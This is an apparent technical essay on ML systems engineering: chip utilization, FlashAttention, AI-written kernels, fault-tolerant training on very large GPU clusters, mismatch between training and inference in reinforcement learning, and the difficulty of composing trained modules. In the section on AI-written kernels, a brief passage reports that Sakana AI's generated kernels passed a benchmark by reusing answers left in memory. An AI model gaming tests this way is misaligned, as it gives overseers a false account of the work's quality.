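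Calculated utilization depends on which peak speed is used as the divisor. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says that vendors' headline speeds typically assume the chip can skip half the multiplications, so dividing by them halves the utilization. The precision of the arithmetic matters as much. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, with 37 billion active parameters, took 2.664 million chip-hours to pre-train on 14.8 trillion tokens. This works out to 3.4e14 FLOP/s per chip, which is 35% of the 16-bit peak but 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications in 8 bits, so the lower figure is the better measure of unused capacity.

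Higher utilization reduces the number of chips needed by a larger percentage than it reduces electricity use, because each chip draws more power. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) measured almost 3,000 training runs on six kinds of GPU and found that power use rises linearly with utilization, as long as arithmetic limits the speed.

### Where the rest of the time goes

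Part of a chip's capacity goes unused while it waits for data from memory. Large matrix multiplications keep the arithmetic circuits busy, but a model also needs many small operations that do little arithmetic on each byte they fetch. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) found that matrix multiplications take about 70% of the running time in the dense Llama 3 405B, but under 50% in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models split their work into smaller multiplications, and sending tokens to the right experts adds about 9% to a layer's running time, even after optimization.

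Chips also lose time waiting for one another. When engineers split a model's layers among groups of chips, the last group is idle until the first batch reaches it, and the first group finishes early. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the idle share as (P − 1) ÷ (P + M − 1), where P is the number of groups and M is the number of small batches that pass through them. With 16 groups and 64 batches, the chips are idle 19% of the time. Without optimization, exchanging tokens between experts on different machines can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time.

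A program can exchange data while it computes, but both tasks use the same chip's resources. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) found in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that doing both at once can add more time to the computation than it saves.

The rest is redundant work and overhead. Training uses each layer's intermediate results twice, and many programs save memory by discarding them after the first use and recomputing them for the second. In a controlled test at Ai2, recomputing every layer reduced peak memory by about a quarter and throughput by about a fifth. Each kernel also takes time to start, and small mistakes inside one can slow it significantly. Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026) reports that a few unnecessary instructions for keeping memory accesses in order reduced one kernel's performance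 by more than 10%.

### FlashAttention

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the tokens' values. Suppose one attention head processes 8,192 tokens, each represented by 128 numbers, and the program computes the full 8,192 by 8,192 grid of scores. The grid has 67 million entries and takes up 134 MB at 16 bits per entry. A simple program writes the scores to memory, reads them back to compute the weights, then writes the weights and reads them back to compute the average. This moves 537 MB, although the inputs and output take up only 8 MB. An H100 needs about 160 microseconds to move the data and about 35 to do the arithmetic.

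*FlashAttention* (2022), by Tri Dao and colleagues, avoids storing the grid. The program loads a block of tokens into the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits, computes their scores, and discards the scores after using them.

The difficulty is that each weight depends on the sum over all tokens, which the program doesn't know until the last block. It therefore keeps two running totals and divides at the end. Say three tokens have unnormalized weights of 1, 3 and 4 and values of 10, 20 and 30. The first block holds two tokens and gives 1 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 70, with a weight total of 4. The second adds 4 × 30 = 120, with a weight of 4. Dividing 190 by 8 gives 23.75, exactly what the full grid would give. (The weights are exponentials and can become huge, so the real program also rescales both totals whenever it meets a higher score.)

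In one of the paper's tests, which included the training step, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard method because it recomputed scores it had discarded. But it moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. More typical gains are two- to threefold, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). The FlashAttention paper also proves that no exact method can need asymptotically less memory traffic than FlashAttention for every size of on-chip memory.

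### From framework code to a kernel

Attention can be written in a few lines of PyTorch that multiply, normalize, and multiply again. By default, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as it reaches it, using a prewritten kernel. Every kernel reads its inputs from main memory and writes its output back.

A compiler can produce faster code if it processes several operations together. It records them as a graph and merges neighbouring operations into one kernel. Scaling a list of numbers, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero requires reading and writing the list three times with separate kernels, but only once with a merged kernel. For large matrix multiplications, the compiler usually calls a library that the chip maker tuned by hand. JAX also relies on such a compiler.

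FlashAttention required more than merging operations, because the normalization step seems to need the whole grid first. Somebody had to notice that running totals give the same answer, and Dao and colleagues then wrote the kernel by hand in CUDA, NVIDIA's low-level programming language. PyTorch now includes it, so other researchers can use it with a single line of code if they want ordinary attention.

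### Large training runs

ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024) reported 55.2% utilization on 12,288 GPUs for a dense model with 175 billion parameters. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 38% to 43% for its largest model, depending on the number of chips and the length of the texts. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts utilization in frontier training at 40% to 70%, which roughly fits these two runs but is too high for most later ones.

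ByteDance's newer *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) reports that training a mixture-of-experts model with 352 billion parameters used 32% of the GPUs' capacity, which fell to 28% as the company added GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training, or 18% including the slow steps after each restart. Ai2 reached 8.6e14 useful FLOP/s per chip with a model of 1.2 trillion parameters. NVIDIA's own software reached the highest speed, in a benchmark with DeepSeek-V3's design.

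| Run | Chips | Useful FLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale, dense | 12,288 A100s | 1.7e14 | 55% | – |
| Llama 3 405B, dense | 16,384 H100s | 4.0e14 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3, sparse | 2,048 H800s | 3.4e14 | 35% | 17% |
| Beam | B300s | 4.7e14 | 21% | – |
| Tao and colleagues, sparse | 512 B300s | 8.6e14 | 38% | 19% |
| Megatron Core, sparse | GB300s | 1.2e15 | 49% | 25% |

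Utilization has fallen since 2024, even though each chip now does up to seven times as much useful work. This is because peak speeds rose faster than memory and network speeds, and developers switched to sparse models, which do less arithmetic for each parameter they store. NVIDIA says recent mixture-of-experts models cost an order of magnitude less to train than dense models of equal quality. A saving that large would easily make up for losing half the utilization, but a twofold saving would only offset the loss.

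### Running a finished model

Epoch AI assumes that running models uses 5% to 30% of a chip's peak capacity, based partly on its own estimates for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. SemiAnalysis's test of V4 Pro can be used to check this range. With 4,096 requests, the eight chips that generated the answers used 8% of their 8-bit peak. Across all 32 chips, including those that processed the prompts, the figure was 18%. With a single user, it was about 0.02%.

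The gain from better software depends on the model and on the software being replaced. ByteDance's *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) puts attention and experts on separate chips, so that each expert receives tokens from many groups of users at once. On two public mixture-of-experts models, each GPU generated up to 2.56 times as many tokens as with the open-source program vLLM, and up to 1.28 times as many as with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. On a larger model that vLLM had to split across two machines, the ratios were 7.11 and 1.90. The TensorRT-LLM comparisons are the better guide to how much improvement remains, since a company with a large service would already be using something close to the best available software.

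### Which algorithms look efficient

Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google argued in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) that this software also influences research. Their example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design from Geoffrey Hinton's group. It multiplies small matrices, often 4 × 4, where an ordinary network multiplies single numbers. This ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, because no kernel existed for it. Frameworks had to copy and rearrange the data to fit existing kernels, which wasted time and memory. Barham and Isard describe a loop in which engineers tune a few large kernels for popular models, researchers choose designs that fit those kernels, and engineers then tune for the same designs again.

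Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues more broadly that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Neural networks, for example, lost out for decades. Hooker recalls that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognized cats, and that a year later another group did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

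Researchers have since measured the handicap by writing better kernels. In *ThunderKittens*, Spector, Arora and colleagues (2024) built a small set of tools for writing kernels and compared the resulting kernels with the best existing ones. Theirs were 10% to 40% faster on the backward pass of ordinary attention, which many people had already optimized. On two rival designs, state-space models and linear attention, they were 8 and 14 times faster. Anyone who had timed linear attention with the old kernels would have made it look up to 14 times slower than it needed to be.

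A good kernel for the established design can also make alternatives less useful. Before FlashAttention, many researchers tried replacing attention with approximations that needed less arithmetic, but often found that these ran no faster. FlashAttention then made exact attention about as fast as the approximations, which removed much of the reason to use them.

Software now supports some kinds of sparse network better than it used to. When Tao and colleagues added experts to a model on software built for dense networks, training slowed down even though the useful work per token hardly changed. They rebuilt much of the software, and current frameworks from NVIDIA and others have kernels that multiply many unequal groups of tokens at once. State-space layers have also reached production, for example in NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 models. Each expert is still a dense matrix, though, and current software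 and chips do little to speed up a network in which individual connections are missing at random, as in the brain. NVIDIA's chips can skip zeros only in a regular pattern of two in every four values.

Model designers also adapt their models to the chips. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel says that DeepSeek shaped its experts for NVIDIA's Hopper chips and that TPUs struggle to run them. The fit between model and chip also matters for Byrnes's prediction that an algorithm like the cortex's could run on one gaming card. His simplified neuron needs very little arithmetic, but no standard kernel computes it, so a first test in PyTorch could easily make the idea look hopeless.

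### Dettmers and Fu

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers of Ai2, who is known for methods that store models in fewer bits, argues that GPUs have almost stopped improving. He says performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that engineers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, circuits for matrix multiplication, faster memory, then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

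His reason is that moving data takes more resources relative to computing as transistors shrink. Someone could build a chip that performs 1e19 operations per second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough. He also argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to supply those resources, and without them he expects scaling to continue for one or two more years. He thinks the transformer is already close to the physical optimum, so a superintelligence couldn't improve it much. His definition of AGI also requires physical work, which is a higher bar than most of the estimates above use.

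Dan Fu, who leads kernel research at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later with *Yes, AGI Can Happen – A Computational Perspective*. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he estimates that training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 use about 20% of the chips' capacity, and that running models often uses a single-digit percentage. He sees further gains in 4-bit training, which raises the chips' peak speed. He also points out that the models available then had been trained on old hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

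Fu's 20% agrees with the 17% calculated above for DeepSeek-V3, which means he is dividing by the 8-bit peak. Perfect software would then get at most five times as much computation from the same chips. That equals 14 months of growth if training compute grows fourfold a year, and the actual gain would be smaller because nobody reaches 100% of the peak. So Fu is right that software has room to improve, but the improvement would only delay the limit that Dettmers describes.

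Dettmers's claim that chips have hit a wall is the weaker part of his case. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of chip performance falls about 30% a year, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. NVIDIA measured matrix multiplications on Blackwell Ultra at seven times the speed of Hopper, but this is the vendor's own figure and includes the gain from switching to 4-bit numbers, one of the features Dettmers says can't be repeated. The Rubin GPU is a better test because it can be compared with the B300 at the same precision. It has about 1.8 times the B300's 16-bit speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. Chips are therefore still improving without lower precision, though whether they are improving per dollar also depends on their prices.

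Dettmers's claim that the transformer is close to optimal matters more for how much hardware human-level AI needs, but he supports it only with a general argument about local and distant information. The claim might be true of designs that resemble the transformer, but Byrnes expects human-level AI to come from a design that doesn't.

Dettmers and Fu agree on more than their titles suggest. Dettmers thinks that serving software better than vLLM would let small operators run a 300-billion-parameter model as efficiently as OpenAI runs its own models. When the two debated in The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both recommended using AI agents for programming, and Fu said that agents could now help even with GPU kernels, which he called the "final boss".

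### Kernels written by AI

AI systems are well suited to optimizing kernels because a program can check a kernel's output and measure its speed. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. AlphaEvolve made one of the matrix multiplication kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by only 1% because one kernel accounts for a small part of a run. It also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. Experts had already tuned the code in both cases.

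*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences that a kernel could merge, and 50 complete networks. The model gets PyTorch code and has to write a faster replacement. The score is the share of tasks on which the replacement is correct and faster by a chosen factor. The best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

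In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) then trained a model with 32 billion parameters to revise its kernels over several attempts, using the test results as feedback. The share of correct kernels rose from 56% to 82%. The average speed rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of PyTorch's free, ready-made code, so the kernels ended up only slightly faster than that code.

Claims of larger speedups need checking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced kernels that it said were 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Users soon found that some had passed the test by reusing correct answers it had left in memory. Sakana acknowledged the error and later published a stricter benchmark, *robust-kbench*.

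In Anthropic's test, an AI model receives a whole program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and has to make the program run as fast as possible. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The code started out slow, so similar speed-ups are unlikely on a company's main training run. Engineers do use such tools on real systems, though. Tao and colleagues, for example, say that AI helped them write their kernels.

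A 52-fold gain from utilization alone would require the original program to have used less than 2% of the chip's capacity. Software that already uses 30% can become at most 3.3 times as fast without changing what it computes. If better algorithms cut the necessary arithmetic to a third each year, they match that 3.3-fold gain in 13 months, and there is no known limit to how much they can save.

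## What frameworks lack for jobs on thousands of chips

Training a large model takes thousands of machines and often lasts months. PyTorch and JAX provide only part of the software for jobs of this size, and laboratories have written much of the rest themselves. Some of the missing software would reduce the number of chips needed, while the rest would mainly save engineers' time.

### Surviving failures

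In ordinary large-scale training, each chip processes its share of the data, and none can continue until they have all combined their results, so one broken chip stops the whole job. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. About 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same interruption rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about once every half hour.

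The standard protection against failures is a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything the job needs to resume. After a failure, every chip loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since. PyTorch can save checkpoints in the background, and Fontaine writes in *Fast, fault-tolerant PyTorch training on AI Runtime* that this lets a job save often with almost no slowdown. He warns that the program must also save its position in the training data, or the resumed job may train on the wrong data without raising an error.

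Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that Llama 3's training run lost about 2.1% of its time to failures and checkpoints, assuming it saved a checkpoint every 4 minutes and each took 2.5 seconds. Saving checkpoints takes about 1% of the time, and repeating an average of 2 minutes of work after a failure every three hours takes about another 1%. The estimate therefore includes no time for restarting the job. Meta says only that more than 90% of the time went to useful training.

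Restarts also take longer on bigger jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta needed up to 10 minutes to restart a job of that size. Part of that time goes to connecting the GPUs through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes, so if each restart took 10 minutes, the job would train for only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time.

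They therefore trained 12 copies of the model, each on 8,192 GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its copy restarts. It fetches the current parameters from a healthy copy while the others train on new data. At the end of the step, all copies add up their gradients, the parameter changes that each has computed. The recovering copy contributes zeros, applies the same total as the others and is then up to date. In a test on 98,000 H100s, one failure and recovery stopped the whole job for about 3 minutes. For the other 7 minutes of the repair, 11 of the 12 copies kept working, so effective time rises to (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18, or 80%.

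The expected failure rate may be too high. On a job with 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job with 100,000 GPUs, eight per server, would be interrupted once every 50 minutes. Full restarts would leave 80% of the time for training, and the new method would raise this to 93%.

Google does something similar with its own TPU chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that a failure interrupts training for tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more, and that training then continues at about 97% of full speed during the repair. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but the chips still spent 93.4% of the time computing. About 4.5% of the steps were repeats or rollbacks, so 89% of the time went to new training.

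These percentages exclude spare chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that on the newer Ironwood machines, four jobs of 32 racks each leave 16 racks as spares. Those spares make up 11% of the machine and are idle unless smaller jobs can use them in the meantime.

Open software can now do much of this. torchft, a PyTorch tool, lets healthy groups of machines continue while a failed group recovers. PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* describes a test with a 1-billion-parameter model on 300 GPUs in 30 groups. With a failure every minute, the job kept 81% of its normal efficiency. When failures came every 15 seconds on average, most steps failed, but the model still learned. The job used no checkpoints, because a recovering group could always copy the parameters from a healthy one. The test doesn't show how well torchft would work on 100,000 GPUs, where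 Meta found that even setting up connections was a problem.

### Splitting the model

Llama 3's 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB at 16 bits each, about ten times the memory of an H100. Training also needs memory for gradients and other data, so engineers combine several ways of dividing the work among chips.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips gets | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
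| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and part of the data | Gradients, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each large matrix | Partial results within every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The output of one group's layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens, before and after each layer of experts |
| Context parallelism | Part of each long text | Keys and values for attention |

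PyTorch includes FSDP, a form of data parallelism in which each chip stores only a fraction of the model and fetches the rest when needed. Meta combined this with tensor, pipeline and context parallelism. If each method divides the chips by a power of two, there are 680 ways to divide 16,384 chips among the four. Many of these would need more memory than the chips have or send too much data over slow links. Meta's engineers wrote one program to estimate memory use and another to predict speed, then used both to compare the options. They also found that the first group of chips in the pipeline ran out of memory sooner and the last had extra work, so they removed one layer from each.

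JAX automates more of the job. The programmer states how to divide the data and parameters, and the compiler works out which chips must exchange what. Google used this for a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,096 TPUs, splitting the model 16 ways and making 16 copies within each pod of 256 chips (*Gemma*, 2024). People still chose those numbers, and a bad choice can keep the program from running. *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (2026) gives the example of an eight-way tensor split that fails because the model's key-value heads don't divide evenly among eight chips.

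### DeepSeek's custom code

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, and spread the model's experts over several servers. By DeepSeek's account, exchanging tokens between servers took about as long as the computation itself.

DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own training framework. They sent small batches through the pipeline from both ends, so the chips could exchange tokens for one batch while computing another. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication and wrote some of that code in PTX, a language close to the chip's own instructions. They also changed the model, limiting each token to experts on at most four servers.

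NVIDIA found that, without such work, exchanges can take 60% of the training time for this model. Hiding them completely would then make training 2.5 times as fast, so custom code can save more than half the chips on a sparse model with slow links. A dense model on a faster network would gain much less.

Meta also had to replace part of NCCL to keep its 12 copies running. NCCL normally sets the list of participating GPUs at the start, so removing one means rebuilding the connections. It also runs mostly on GPUs, which are poorly suited to handling failures. Meta's version handles failures on CPUs and uses the GPUs only to move and add the data. It ran about as fast as NCCL and used two of each H100's processing units instead of four.

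### One program or many

By default, PyTorch and JAX start the same program on every machine. Each copy looks up its own number to find out which part of the job to do, and the copies exchange data at fixed points. This approach is fast because each machine sends instructions to its own chips over a short connection. It becomes awkward when machines have different tasks, because each copy has information only about its own part and the programmer has to write the code that coordinates them.

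The alternative is one controller program that directs all the machines. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) explains that older systems of this kind were slow because their instructions had to cross the data-centre network, which typically takes about ten times as long as sending them within a machine. The controller's plans also became enormous, since sending data from 1,000 chips to another 1,000 could require a million entries.

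Google's Pathways records such a transfer as a single entry. It also sends out later instructions before earlier steps have finished, which is possible because the sizes of most results are known in advance. On 2,048 TPUs, it matched the speed of the usual approach. It doesn't reduce the hardware needed for an ordinary model, but it makes irregular designs easier to try. Google says the central view also made Gemini's recovery system relatively simple to build. According to *Introduction to Pathways on Cloud*, Google Cloud now offers the system to customers, though JAX still uses separate copies by default.

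In October 2025, PyTorch (2025) introduced Monarch, an open tool of this kind for PyTorch users. It lets a single script treat thousands of processes as one array and give different instructions to different parts of it. This is useful for reinforcement learning. For example, slides from PyTorch (2025) show a job in which one component runs as 16 copies on 8 GPUs each, another as a single copy on 128 GPUs, and a third as 16 copies that need no GPU.

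In tests of Monarch on 16 to 2,048 GPUs, reinforcement learning gave results close to those of existing software. In another test, a job on 240 H100s recovered from a crashed process in 90 seconds on average and from the loss of a machine in two and a half minutes. PyTorch's *Monarch*, published about six months after the launch, reports that VeRL, a popular reinforcement learning program, runs on Monarch with identical results and no loss of speed. But VeRL's code called Ray, an older coordination tool, in many unexpected places, so moving it to Monarch took more work than its design suggested.

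### When the writer and the trainer disagree

In reinforcement learning, laboratories generate answers with fast serving software such as vLLM and adjust the model with a separate training system. The two systems load the same parameters, but their kernels round numbers differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

The difference in probability is usually tiny. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports an average of about 0.001 in the affected answers, but a single token could have a probability above 0.4 in the program that writes the answers and about 0.01 in the trainer. Training then reinforces a choice that the trainer's version of the model would almost never make. A few such tokens, or even one, often caused a collapse in which the updates became very large and the model's output became increasingly random.

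Training can also collapse for other reasons, so *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares ordinary training with a system in which the two programs agree exactly. It finds that the mismatch alone is a significant cause.

One remedy is to give each token a weight,

weight = probability in the trainer ÷ probability in the writing program

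A token with a probability of 0.01 in the trainer and 0.4 in the inference engine gets a weight of 0.025, so it has a fortieth of its normal influence. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this weight corrects only the choice of the current token and doesn't account for the chance that the trainer's version would never have written the text before it.

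The LongCat-Next team found that some remedies delayed the collapse by only a few steps, but strictly filtering out the affected data prevented it. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch changes as training proceeds and that smaller updates suppress it, so its method halves the update size at regular intervals. Filtering discards text that the chips have already generated, and smaller updates can slow learning. Making the two programs agree exactly avoids the problem, but usually requires slower kernels.

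### Getting the same answer twice

A language model can answer the same prompt differently even when the program always picks the most likely token. The cause is again rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 1e20 and then subtracting 1e20 gives 0, while subtracting 1e20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

The same prompt can get different answers depending on how many other people are using the model, according to an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab quoted by Willison (2025). More users make the batch larger, and a kernel may divide a long sum among several of a chip's parallel units when the batch is small but give the whole sum to one unit when it is large. This slightly changes the resulting numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the change can affect which one ranks higher,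 and therefore the rest of the answer. Many people had blamed the unpredictable order in which the parallel units finish their work, but the company found that running a model usually involves no additions whose order depends on that.

Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different answers with ordinary kernels and the same answer every time with the new kernels. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, reports an overhead of about 34%. If that means each answer takes 34% longer, a service needs about a third more chips to handle the same load.

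Repeatability also helps engineers find chips that make mistakes without crashing. During Gemini 2.5's training, the system repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the results chip by chip. It repeated 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats involved a real hardware error, which is about one in every 6,700 training steps. The system found faulty chips within minutes, while finding them in earlier runs could take hours.

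Meta traced 37 interruptions to seven servers, which sometimes took several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Meta now tests suspect servers by running the same training several times on each, but has to turn off FlashAttention's optimizations to make the results repeatable.

### Other chips and distant data centres

PyTorch code for NVIDIA chips can run on AMD's, but it often runs slowly at first because AMD's chips need their own tuned kernels. Software work alone made DeepSeek's V4 Pro over a hundred times as fast on AMD's chips.

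The tools for running large jobs on AMD chips are catching up with those for NVIDIA's. *Resilient Large-Scale Training* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes running torchft on AMD clusters with hundreds of GPUs, and PyTorch describes moving Monarch to AMD as well. An earlier test of DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 AMD GPUs reached 96% scaling efficiency, meaning that adding chips barely lowered the speed of each one. That figure doesn't measure how fast each chip was compared with NVIDIA's.

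Moving from GPUs to Google's TPUs can mean rewriting the training program. In the Gemma 4 example, the GPU version used PyTorch, while the TPU version used JAX and different training libraries. The TPU version took 3 to 8 minutes to compile before its first step, and had to compile again whenever the size of its data changed.

Distance between chips matters less for some ways of splitting a model than for others. Meta's 98,000 GPUs were in four buildings, and messages between buildings took 30 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack. Meta therefore kept each copy of the model inside one building and sent only gradients between buildings. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several data centres, and each pod of 8,960 TPUs processed its own share of the data.

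Both companies have very fast networks. Suppose two distant sites each train a copy of a model with 2 trillion parameters, exchange 16-bit gradients and take 20 seconds per step. Each must send 4 TB per step, or 200 GB per second. A method called DiLoCo lets the sites train separately for many steps before combining their results. If they combine results every 40 steps, 5 GB per second is enough.

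The PyTorch team tried this on its 300 GPUs, which had a slow network. Combining results every 40 steps raised throughput from about 1,200 to 4,000 tokens per second. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, but the small model used in the test still learned. The test didn't establish whether it learned as much from each token, and the drift might affect a larger model more or less.

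### Which gaps take more chips

The table gives the number of chips needed to finish training in the same time, relative to a job without the problem.

| Problem | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| A failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips | 2.3x | 1.25x |
| A failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 chips | 1.25x | 1.08x |
| Exchanging tokens between experts | Up to 2.5x | 1x if computation hides it all |
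| Slow network between groups of chips | 3.3x | 1x if the model learns as much per token |

Mismatch in reinforcement learning also raises the hardware needed, because a run that collapses wastes its computation. Nobody seems to have published how often that happens. Choosing a split, coordinating different programs and moving to another chip mostly take engineering time, but they also require more hardware if the team settles for a poor split or an untuned kernel.

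Nearly all of these problems concern training. At Llama 3's failure rate, one chip causes an interruption about once every six years, so a copy of V4 Pro running on eight chips would stop about once every nine months. Someone who already had a human-level AI that fit on a few chips could run it without most of this software.

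## What frameworks lack for systems built from many parts

Better kernels and more reliable training jobs help with a model that somebody has already designed. Some people have a different complaint about frameworks, which is that they make it too hard to combine existing designs into new ones, and that this delays general AI. A commenter who works on the software that runs AI models made this argument in forum discussions, apparently in 2023. It has four premises:

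- Useful techniques lie scattered across thousands of papers, often in hand-made code that only a few specialists know how to adapt.
- If programmers collected these techniques in a library of composable modules, a short file could describe a whole AI by listing its networks and which outputs go to which inputs. A search program could then try new designs by changing the file.
- A very large benchmark would pick out the general designs. A program would grade the tasks, which would be too varied to memorise and hard even for the best people. Designs would score highest for combining lessons from several tasks in a new way, and for being simple. One of the tasks would be to design a better AI for the same benchmark.
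- Once all this existed, progress would depend mostly on computing power.

The commenter admitted that the library and the benchmark would take a lot of human work, and that blind guessing would fail because there are too many designs. Choosing one of 1,000 modules for each of ten places already gives 1e30 possible designs.

### What $33 million of chips would buy

The commenter guessed that such an AI might have 10 trillion parameters, but admitted making the number up. If each H100 can handle about 10 billion parameters during training, the AI would need 1,000 chips, which would cost $33 million at $33,000 each. Developers would need many clusters of this size to test designs in parallel. The commenter thought the estimate was probably right to within a factor of ten.

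The size seems reasonable for a leading model today. *papetoast's Shortforms* lists sizes inferred from models' accuracy on a test, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Another user had enough objections to these estimates to write a full investigation of them. Nesov thinks Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 probably have several trillion parameters each (*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*).

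But the $33 million only pays for enough chips to hold the model in memory. At the speed Meta reached with Llama 3, 1,000 H100s do 4e17 useful FLOP/s. Suppose the model uses 3% of its parameters per token, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro does, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Training would then need 6 × 3e11 × 1.5e13 = 2.7e25 FLOP and take over two years on these chips. A dense model of the same size, trained by Chinchilla's rule, would take about 950 years. The chips to test 100 sparse designs at full size in about two years would cost $3.3 billion.

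Developers could test small versions instead, but a design's advantage may appear only at larger scale. This seems to have been true of much of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. A search that tested only small models could therefore reject the best design.

### Why trained parts are hard to combine

Frameworks already make it easy to combine untrained parts. In PyTorch, a layer that turns 32 numbers into 10 takes one line of code, and any layer that accepts 10 numbers can follow it. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, who interviewed 23 people involved in machine learning, concluded in 2022 that writing a model in a framework was no longer a bottleneck.

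Training makes the parts of a neural network depend on each other. An ordinary sorting function has a fixed job, so a programmer can replace it with a faster one without changing the rest of the program. A trained layer outputs numbers whose meaning developed along with the layers that use them. Another network trained on the same data may represent the same things with quite different numbers. If someone swaps in one of its layers, the layer may have the right shape, but the combined network will probably produce nonsense until it is trained further.

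Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that quick solutions create later. Drawing on experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues described how machine learning adds to this debt in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). One cause, which they called "Changing Anything Changes Everything", is that when one input to a model changes, the best weights for all the other inputs may change too.

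Correcting an error in one part of a system can make the system's output worse. Suppose one model estimates a 60% chance of rain when the true chance is 80%, and a second model has learned to add 20 percentage points to that estimate. If someone fixes the first model, the second will output a 100% chance of rain.

The same can happen when models vote. Suppose three models answer ten questions and each gets three wrong, with no overlap. The majority is right every time. If we replace the first model with a better one that gets only two wrong, but the second model also gets both of those wrong, the majority will now miss them, so improving one part has made the system worse.

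Sculley and colleagues also warn about "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing, so the owners can't tell what an update will break. One remedy is to keep a frozen version of the old model for programs that rely on it, but then somebody has to maintain several versions, and the old ones go out of date. Sculley and colleagues found no widely accepted way to describe a model or a prediction to other software, nothing comparable to what relational databases provide for stored data.

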